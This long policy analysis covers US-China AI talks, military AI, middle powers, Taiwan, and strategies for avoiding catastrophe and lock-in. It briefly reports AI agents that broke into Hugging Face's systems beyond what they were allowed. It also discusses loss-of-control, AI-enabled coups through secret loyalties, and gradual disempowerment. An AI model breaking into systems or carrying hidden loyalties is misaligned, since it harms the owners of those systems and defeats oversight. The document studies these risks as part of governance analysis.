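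Bessent has said later talks could cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, or to the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports these as possible topics that have not been agreed. At the same summit, the two countries promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from getting worse.

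#### The incident channel

The channel is meant to let one government warn the other when AI causes a dangerous accident. Triolo told VOA that for this to work, each government would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents. He said the two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the messages.

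Experts disagree about the threshold. Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country should be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face intrusion would have met Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold would give earlier warning, but each government would have to admit embarrassing failures more often.

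Even a low threshold wouldn't have helped much in July 2026. OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, so if the agents had broken into a Chinese network, Washington would have had nothing to report for those nine days. The channel can work only as quickly as companies notice what their AI is doing, so the auditors and internal teams required by the White House accord may matter more to its success than the telephone line.

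Trust is a problem too. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The victim may not be able to tell which has happened, and a state that attacked on purpose could use the channel to claim an accident. Detailed evidence would make an honest warning more believable but would also reveal how the AI works and where its owner's defences are weak. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if the two sides can protect such information. McGuire suspects the September results were already close to the most the relationship could bear.

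#### Human involvement in military decisions

Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding on television on 20 November. He said both presidents wanted people to take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and did not want AI to act alone in major military actions. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contained this. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry said in its own account that AI should stay under human control, but named no limits on military systems.

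Bessent's wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The first part covers every military decision, while the second covers only major actions. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. If an AI system proposed 300 targets and an officer had an hour to review them, the officer would have 12 seconds for each. That would satisfy a loose rule about human involvement without leaving the officer time to think.

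Armies have strong reasons to prefer the loose rule. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. He supports the understanding, but thinks that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever AI recommends. The 2024 pledge covers far less but is easier to interpret, because it is clear what counts as using a nuclear weapon. Both pledges are hard to verify, because a missile looks the same from outside whether a person or a program launched it.

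By late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The summit's other results were also limited. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it, so it isn't clear whether they meant AI in general. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, they promised an action plan for "strategic stability" and more cooperation on AI.

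Trump and Xi may have a chance to say more at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump expects Xi to attend. But their trade truce runs out in January, so chips and minerals could easily take up most of the meeting.

### What other states can do

Very few other countries can compete at the frontier. Segal counts 40 notable AI models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. Many middle powers now talk of AI sovereignty, meaning control over their own chips, data centres and models, but Segal isn't sure they can achieve it. These countries also hope that using AI well will matter as much as inventing it.

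Leicht thinks a middle power's best approach depends on what the great powers do. If Washington and Beijing share their best AI only with trusted partners, a middle power has to choose a side, make itself hard to replace, and prove that it can keep secrets. If they sell freely, it mostly needs the money to buy. The hardest case is one where the United States restricts access while China offers slightly weaker AI cheaply to everyone. A middle power that chose China would save money, but could regret it if American AI suddenly became essential to its security.

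The world looked closest to this last case when Leicht was writing. China's proposed controls on hacking tools now suggest that the world is moving somewhat towards the case where both powers restrict access, which would leave neutral countries less room to bargain.

Supply chains give a few states influence. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. On a visit to Beijing, the Dutch foreign minister said that export controls are a Dutch decision and that he opposes an American bill that would further restrict sales of such machines to China. He and his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, also agreed that military AI needs international rules and that the UN should help write them. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports both positions.

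The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could in principle go further and refuse to supply either great power unless it accepted limits on AI. Together they make the chipmaking machines, processors and much of the memory that frontier AI needs. But refusing would be very difficult, because several of them rely on the United States for their defence, and the Dutch company ASML's machines contain American parts. A refusal would also take effect slowly, because the chips already in data centres would keep running. The threat might still help in negotiating a gradual slowdown, but it would do little to stop a project months from finishing.

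#### Taiwan

Taiwan has the most influence over the chip supply because TSMC is based there, and it is also in the most danger because China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Triolo describes one way this could happen, in which Beijing acts against Taiwan because it believes American companies using TSMC's chips are close to AGI.

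For Beijing, a blockade would have an advantage over sabotaging data centres in the United States, because it would not begin with an attack on American soil. But it would mainly stop future deliveries, so Beijing would have to act early against an American project, before knowing how dangerous the project was.

China's shift to its own chips could make this temptation stronger, because China would lose less if a war closed TSMC's factories. The United States could protect itself by making more of its chips at home, but it would then have less reason to defend Taiwan. Both efforts to secure the chip supply are sensible, but they could leave Taiwan more exposed.

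### Conflicts among lesser powers

Research on AI and war has mostly focused on the great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) asks whether other wars deserve more attention, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving armed groups. In 2024 there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946.

They model the most direct route to a great-power war as

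risk = N × I × E × (1 − D)

where N is the rate of smaller conflicts, I the share in which great powers back opposing sides, E the share of those that come under pressure to escalate, and D the share of these dangerous cases that diplomacy defuses. Suppose there are 20 new conflicts a year, I and E are both 10%, and D is 95%. The risk is then about 1% a year. If D fell to 90%, the risk would double to 2%.

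The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Kempkey and colleagues worry about AI's effect on diplomacy. No proxy war during the Cold War led to a direct war between the superpowers, which they attribute to crisis management that succeeded, sometimes barely. Leaders could talk to each other and usually had hours to decide. AI could shorten that time and spread convincing fakes during a crisis. Smaller wars also let great powers test AI weapons, which speeds up the arms race between them. India and Pakistan are a particular concern because, for the first time, they have great-power patrons on opposing sides.

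Kempkey and colleagues think these wars are also likely to make terrorism more harmful, because fighters learn practical skills they can take elsewhere. The link to loss of control is more speculative. A government at war may deploy AI before it is safe, or let it replace officials who have fled or died. Other states might then find it harder to notice a malfunction and stop it.

The paper doesn't measure the risk of great-power war, so it can't compare the two kinds of danger. It estimates whether a risk rises, not by how much, and assumes that capable AI spreads to smaller states and armed groups. Still, it exposes a gap in the agreements between the United States and China. The Shenzhen understanding covers what their own forces do, but a crisis could begin with an autonomous weapon that one of them supplied to someone else.

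### Which strategy does this resemble?

Lonergan and Jensen advised judging a strategy by where a government puts its money and which incentives it sets. By that test, the United States is trying to win the race. It wants more data centres, fewer rules and fewer chips for China. But the strategy of winning safely also requires the leader to use part of its lead for safety work, and the administration has announced no plan to do so. Any slowdown for safety would have to come from the companies, a few of which briefly slowed down in the summer of 2026.

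China is harder to classify, partly because the best-known strategies are written for the leading country. It is trying to catch up and become independent, and it supports global rules that would bind the leader at least as much as itself. Its support for these rules could reflect sincere concern about AI, the natural position of a country that is behind, or both. A good test would be whether China still wanted the same rules after it caught up.

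The understandings between Washington and Beijing provide a small amount of mutual restraint while the two continue to race. They concern things neither side wants, such as a war started by a machine, and Bessent says openly that they don't affect the competition. The two governments haven't agreed on a cap that inspectors could check or on a joint laboratory. Neither has publicly adopted threats of sabotage as policy, although Washington does try to slow Chinese AI through trade controls.

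That makes them easy to agree on but not very informative, since a government determined to dominate its rival could have made the same promises. A law in each country requiring AI companies to report serious incidents would reveal more. Companies would have to give up some secrecy, and the incident channel can't work properly without such a law.

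## Which strategies leave room for a good long-run society?

A country could get through the next ten years without a war or an AI disaster and still leave later generations no say in how they live. Judging strategies by their long-run effects requires some idea of what a good society would need. The philosopher William MacAskill warns against choosing an ideal society and steering towards it, since past utopias mostly look dystopian to later readers. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) sets out his alternative, an intermediate state from which society can find its own way to a near-best future. MacAskill thinks people can recognise a good intermediate state without knowing what the best future looks like, much as a teenager with no idea what to do in life can still tell that a good education keeps options open.

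Five tests seem reasonable for such a state.

- People keep control of the AI systems they depend on, and of the large decisions about their future.
- No person, company or state rules unchecked.
- There is no catastrophic war.
- People can correct mistakes, including mistakes about what is right.
- Most people share in the benefits.

The list combines three sources, none of which gives exactly these five tests. The tests about divided power and correctable mistakes come mainly from MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse. The tests about control and war draw more on RAND's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which names two conditions for benefiting from AI. People have to keep meaningful influence as they live alongside AI, and relations between rival powers have to stay stable enough for anyone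 to build the arrangements that make this possible. The test about benefits draws on the engineer Eric Drexler, who looks for goals that all sides can share.

The RAND researchers also think Washington and Beijing both want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed", according to a Fudan University summary of the RAND report (Yuan, 2026). That shared interest is narrow, but it covers both a takeover by AI and conquest by a rival.

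### Where these authors disagree

MacAskill thinks a society could avoid every disaster and still waste most of its potential. In his main example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century without a permanent catastrophe, and a surviving future is 10% as good as the best realistically achievable one. The expected value of the future is therefore 8% of the best outcome. Eliminating the risk would raise it to 10%, while making surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. On these figures, raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as eliminating the risk.

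This would make the tests about power and mistakes at least as important as avoiding disaster. But MacAskill isn't confident that work on the quality of the future should come first, because he doesn't know how much anyone can do about it now. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a related model in the series gives every future a positive value, although people could easily create futures full of suffering. RAND's two conditions avoid most of this dispute, because a government can want its people to keep their influence without a theory of how good the future might be.

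MacAskill also puts less weight on human control than RAND does. He wants AI to accept correction but also to have good values, so that it would push back against a user with bad aims, as an honest adviser pushes back against a president. Such an AI would be a check on a would-be dictator, but also on everyone else, and somebody has to choose its values. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that a handful of companies decide the character of AI systems to which society may hand a growing share of its decisions.

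Drexler is more hopeful that conflict can be avoided. The title of his 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, combines "utopia" with the economist's idea of a change that leaves nobody worse off. In the talk, he asks what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. He argues that fighting over them would make little sense, because cooperation would be a safer way to become much richer. In a 2024 essay of the same name, he adds that cooperation can still be the better choice even when a larger share for one side means a smaller share for the other.

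Suppose two states have 50 units of wealth each, AI will raise the total from 100 to 100,000, and each state values every tenfold increase in its own wealth equally. If they share the new total equally, each becomes a thousand times richer, a gain of three tenfold steps. If they fight, the winner takes everything and gains about 3.3 steps, while the loser keeps its original 50 and gains nothing. A state should therefore fight only if its chance of winning is above 91%. If AI raised the total only tenfold, a 77% chance would be enough.

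The weak point is the assumption about what states value. A government that wants to be stronger than its rival cares about its share of resources, which can grow only if another country's share shrinks. Rendall and colleagues accept that abundance might ease conflict, but they also cite the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal, who argues that AI can't end scarcity. MacAskill worries that a country could use the new resources to become dominant. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that used a temporary lead to claim energy and materials in space might outgrow all the others without going to war.

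### The five strategies compared

The table gives rough judgements, on the assumption that each strategy works more or less as its supporters intend.

| Strategy | People keep control | Nobody rules unchecked | No catastrophic war | People can correct mistakes | Benefits reach most people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win the race | Only if the lead is long enough | Poor | Risky until someone wins | Poor | The winner decides |
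| Deter by sabotage | Better if threats slow the riskiest work | Good between states, uncertain within them | Poor | Fair while the standoff lasts | Uneven |
| Mutual restraint | Uncertain | Good between states, uncertain within them | Fair | Good | Uneven |
| Verified limits | Good while they hold | Fair, if the enforcers answer to someone | Good, unless enforcement leads to war | Good, if members can revise the limits | Broad but late |
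| Shared project | Fair, since it removes some pressure to hurry | Depends on who can say no | Good among members | Depends on who can say no | Good among members |

No strategy does well on every test. Winning the race has the most serious problem, because success itself endangers the division of power and the chance to correct mistakes.

### If one side wins

A coup normally needs many people, and some of them may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. In MacAskill's summary, they describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could build AI that is loyal to them personally rather than to an institution. Somebody could give an AI a secret loyalty. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is very good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

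There are defences against all of these. Developers could make AI obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, test it for hidden loyalties, and limit what even their own senior executives can do with it. An army could buy its AI from several suppliers, and several branches of government could oversee it. But a government in a race may see each measure as a delay or a security risk. Katzke and Futerman point out that a race project would have to work quickly and in secret, so the public would have no say in it. The country might then win the race before building any of these safeguards.

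As is often argued, a democracy would probably use its victory better than a dictatorship would, at least at first. MacAskill includes faster AI development in democracies and export controls on autocracies among the ways to prevent a dictatorship from dominating the world. But he would also like to stop any single country from becoming dominant, because even a democracy could turn autocratic once it no longer needs people's labour for its economy or its army.

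#### Why the result might last

Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that becomes very hard to reverse. Past regimes have been bad at achieving it because rulers die, their successors want other things, and officials reinterpret old orders. In sixteenth-century England, for example, Mary I had Protestants burned at the stake, but her successor, Elizabeth I, executed Catholics.

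In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove these causes of change. An institution run by AGI could store an exact record of its founders' values, copy it to many places, and keep enforcing those values for millions of years. MacAskill adds that new technology might let rulers live indefinitely, giving them selfish as well as ideological reasons to hold on to power.

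A regime wouldn't need all of this on its first day. It could use its early years to make itself safer, then use the extra time to make itself safer still. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and a little mathematics shows how it works. The chance that a regime lasts for t years is

e^(−H)

where H is the sum of its yearly risks of losing power up to that point. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the regime has a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. Now suppose the risk starts at 1% but halves every 50 years, as surveillance improves and rivals disappear. H then never rises above about 0.72, and the regime has a 49% chance of lasting forever. In general, the yearly risk has to fall faster than 1/t for a regime to have any chance of permanence.

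The decisive mistake could therefore come well before a regime looks permanent. It would be very hard to spot, since each new precaution might be reasonable on its own. A government facing cheap biological weapons, for example, has good reasons for more surveillance, and those reasons may not weaken with time.

MacAskill mentions the American founders as a possible example of benign lock-in. Their liberal values have lasted more than 250 years in modified form, and with the help of AGI, an American victory could make them last much longer. But the constitution of 1787 protected slavery, and Americans had to change it. A more effective means of enforcing the founders' values might have prevented that change.

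### If the rivalry lasts

Deterrence and mutual restraint both preserve several great powers, so neither lets one state dictate to the rest. They protect the people inside each state much less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose its influence without a coup or an AI rebellion. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. If AI takes over more of those roles, leaders have less reason to respond to what people want. Each replacement could be reasonable on its own, and most would probably save money.

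Rivalry makes this harder to resist. A ministry that has a person check every decision will be slower than a rival country's ministry that doesn't, and the delay may harm an army sooner. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing*, an online discussion, asks whether groups that invest in safety, beauty and human influence would systematically lose to groups that don't. If so, a stable balance of power could preserve the states while their citizens lost control of them.

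People who don't work still have rights, which is some reason for hope. Pensioners have a lot of political influence in most democracies. But other voters there expect to grow old themselves, and governments still depend on the taxes of people who work. A whole population of pensioners, supported by machines owned by a few companies, would have less to bargain with.

MacAskill suggests giving ordinary citizens very good AI advisers, so that they can see what is happening and defend their position. The advisers would help citizens understand how they were losing influence, but understanding alone wouldn't let them stop it. Governments could also require human supervision of some automated work. A country that did this alone would lose output, so the rule would probably need an international agreement. This is one reason why RAND's two conditions depend on each other, since states that fear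 for their survival won't slow their own machines to keep people involved.

Threatening sabotage is a worse way to keep up a rivalry than building resilience. Each state would have to stay ready to attack, and would have a standing excuse for secrecy and emergency powers. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend creates less pressure to strike first, which gives leaders more time to notice and correct mistakes. But neither approach gives governments a reason to keep humans in charge.

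### Limits and joint control

A verified limit best preserves human control because it can stop developers from building systems that nobody knows how to control. Its main drawbacks are that it requires surveillance, gives power to its enforcers, and delays the benefits of AI.

The surveillance a limit needs depends on what it covers. Counting chips in large data centres intrudes on very few people, while policing research could intrude on scientists and perhaps on anyone who uses AI. Inspectors would have to search more widely as algorithms improved, so a limit lasting a few years would restrict liberty much less than one lasting decades. The surveillance tools would also remain after the emergency. MacAskill lists widespread surveillance among the measures that rulers may introduce to protect people from new weapons and that would also secure the rulers' own power.

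MacAskill suggests milder limits that would slow the parts of an AI boom outsiders can see. For example, countries could agree on how many chips or power stations each may build in a year. The United States could begin by pledging to limit how much new electricity supply it adds and keeping that pledge, and China could do the same. Countries could also promise not to claim resources in space for now. These limits would not stop AI from improving through better software, but they would slow the growth in armies and economies that better software makes possible.

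An authority strong enough to stop everyone else's AI might itself be hard to stop. MacAskill proposes making new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every constitution "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". Intelsat's interim agreements are a more recent precedent. But MacAskill acknowledges that members might spend huge sums fighting for influence before each renewal. A state could also prepare in secret for the day a limit on AI ran out. One solution would be to let the officials' powers and the voting shares expire but keep the limit in force until members replaced it.

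The same problem is worse in joint projects, because the authority would also own the most powerful AI. MacAskill sees three promising designs for a single leading project or country: one country could lead while power stays divided among several companies and institutions, a coalition of democracies could share power among its members, or every major power could join a global project. He considers a project with China extremely unlikely in the political climate of 2025, but notes that Britain and France became allies in the early 1900s after centuries of war, and Egypt and Israel became partners in the late 1970s after several wars. A global project would share the benefits most widely, but vetoes and off switches would also matter most there, because nobody would be left outside to resist if it went wrong.

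### What does delay cost?

If superintelligence could cure most diseases and slow ageing, people who might have lived will die during any delay. This is the central argument of Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares maintain that if anyone builds AGI, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, *Import AI 445*, 2026).

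Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. Using models that account for safety progress, quality of life and people's preference for earlier benefits, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that giving extra weight to the worst off favours going even faster.

A much simpler calculation shows the reasoning. About 0.7% of the people now alive die each year. Suppose AI would prevent nearly all such deaths, but launching it today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. Launching today would give each person an 80% chance of benefiting. If five years of safety work would cut the risk to 10%, about 96.5% of people would live to see the launch, and the chance of benefiting would be 0.965 × 0.9 = 87%, so waiting is clearly better. If five years would cut the risk only to 18%, the chance would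 be 79%, so waiting would be slightly worse.

So on this view, a delay is worthwhile as long as the risk is falling by more than about 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points a year. That helps explain why, in many of the cases he models, Bostrom prefers to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers would probably learn most about safety once they had the actual system to study. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

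According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, proposes a much longer delay, putting off superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. At the present rate, about 9% of people now alive would die in those fourteen years, so in the example above the delay would be worth it only if it cut the risk from 20% to below about 12%. Someone who thinks alignment is hard but solvable with patient research would expect at least that large a reduction.

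The answer changes for anyone who also counts future generations. If humanity might last for thousands of years, fourteen years is a tiny part of its future, and a delay that cut the risk of extinction by even one percentage point would be well worth it. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he left this view out to avoid making the paper longer, and that it would matter to anyone deciding on the best timing overall. Governments usually count even fewer interests than he does in the paper, since they care much less about people in other countries than about their own.

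In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom's argument supports a race between states less than this reading suggests, because his preferred timing includes a pause that a racing state might not dare to take. He also assumes in his calculation that the benefits would reach people now alive. If a dictator kept the new medicine for a loyal few, most people would have taken the risk without receiving the benefit.

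### A worked comparison

MacAskill's model can help compare a race with an international agreement. It multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe by the value of the future if people avoid it, scored from 0 to 1. The numbers here are invented and more optimistic about the future than his.

- A race is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.
- An agreement that holds is worth 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.
- An agreement that collapses is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

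Let h be the chance that the agreement holds. It is better than the race if

0.76h + 0.40(1 − h) > 0.48

which means h has to be above 0.08/0.36, or about 22%. An agreement that will probably fail can therefore still be the better choice. But suppose a collapse would be much worse, with only a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe and a future worth 0.4 after that. Its value falls to 0.20, and the agreement has to have at least a 50% chance of holding.

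People disagree about what a collapse would be like. A failed agreement could leave an honest state facing a cheat with a secret lead, amid great suspicion, and both sides might have large stocks of chips ready for a sprint. But the agreement might also have allowed time for several years of safety research and given each side a better idea of what the other owns. Someone who expects these gains to outweigh the losses would value a collapse at 0.48 or more, and would then prefer the agreement however unlikely it was to last.

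People also disagree about how well a race would turn out. An optimist about alignment might put the chance of avoiding catastrophe in a race at 95%, which raises the race's value to 0.57. If a collapsed agreement is worth 0.40, the agreement then needs a 47% chance of holding to match the race. Confidence that a democracy would win and share power afterwards has a similar effect.

Bostrom's argument mostly concerns the value of an agreement that holds. If years of surveillance and deaths during the delay cut that value from 0.76 to 0.60, the threshold for h rises from 22% to 40%. The probability that the agreement holds, h, depends on inspectors, chip supplies, and whether leaders in Washington and Beijing fear losing control of AI more than they fear each other.

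The scale stops at zero, which leaves out one more disagreement. Someone who thinks a collapse might lead to a future with more suffering than happiness could value it at −0.20, and the agreement would then need a 71% chance of holding. But a race could also produce such a future, so anyone who lowers the value of a collapse for this reason should think about lowering the value of a race too.

### Can rapid development end well?

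The best case for developing AI quickly rests on greater wealth and better government as well as the lives that new medicine could save. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, mentions enough wealth to give everyone the lifestyle of today's billionaires, and much better tools for cooperation and government. Rendall and colleagues add that AGI could help states monitor arms-control agreements, make promises they can't break, and avoid wars that begin in misjudgement. If so, AI would speed up solutions as well as problems. Countries that waited would have to manage existing dangers with their current institutions, which have not done so especially well.

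The case against speed is that people would have to make permanent decisions before they understood them. MacAskill gives the example of an economy that doubles every six months. It would grow 16-fold in the two years that governments needed to negotiate the first Intelsat agreements, and 256-fold during one four-year presidential term, so voters would be choosing a president for a world that would be very different by the next election. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it is deeply unclear whether political and social systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring. AI advisers could help only if people had good reason to trust them, and people might have to decide that quickly too.

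Alexandr Wang of Meta made this argument from inside the industry on 22 November 2026, in his essay "Superintelligence is Arriving". He wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that the industry should build technology that gives everyone more influence over their own lives. Wang believes this is possible but will probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path", as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He calls it lazy to think that superintelligence is inevitable and that making it safe is the only problem.

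His evidence comes mainly from mathematics. Two days earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpoge had announced a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. According to Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*, the proof has passed several computer checks, and Scientific American reports that independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid. Wang thinks AI research is far less demanding than such a proof, so he expects models to automate it soon and improve themselves in ways that people can't follow.

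That step is weaker than it looks, because a computer can check a proof, and METR found that models do best on work that can be checked this way and worse on tasks that need judgement. Wang himself says the remaining gaps include specialist know-how and experimentation, and experiments can take a long time. But his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact date. If people would lose control of AI that improves itself without limits, they have a reason to set limits whether such AI arrives in one year or ten.

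Wang gives few details about what the industry should do differently, and Free Press Journal notes that he doesn't say whether Meta is on the default path. He was more specific in a follow-up post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), where he says Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has called for all laboratories to use the vast majority of their compute to serve people and customers, not for recursive self-improvement. Such a rule is more useful than a general promise because outsiders could in principle check it. But it would be a weak limit if total compute kept growing. If a company used a tenth of its compute for self-improvement and its total compute tripled every year, that tenth would after three years be 2.7 times the company's total compute today.

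MacAskill is surprisingly hopeful about getting governments to slow down. He thinks leaders in both Washington and Beijing would dislike a very fast intelligence explosion, because they already hold power and have little reason to gamble on a new order. Each government would also probably notice if the other sped up, so they would have many chances to reciprocate restraint.

Rapid development seems compatible with a good outcome as long as somebody can stop it before any irreversible steps. A country could quickly adopt AI for medicine, science and public services while holding back from fully automating AI research or giving AI command of its armed forces. Bostrom would go further before stopping than Wang or the AI Futures Project, and they may never agree on how much risk is worth taking. But even Bostrom's timetable needs a pause near the end, when a state in a close race would find it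 hardest to wait.
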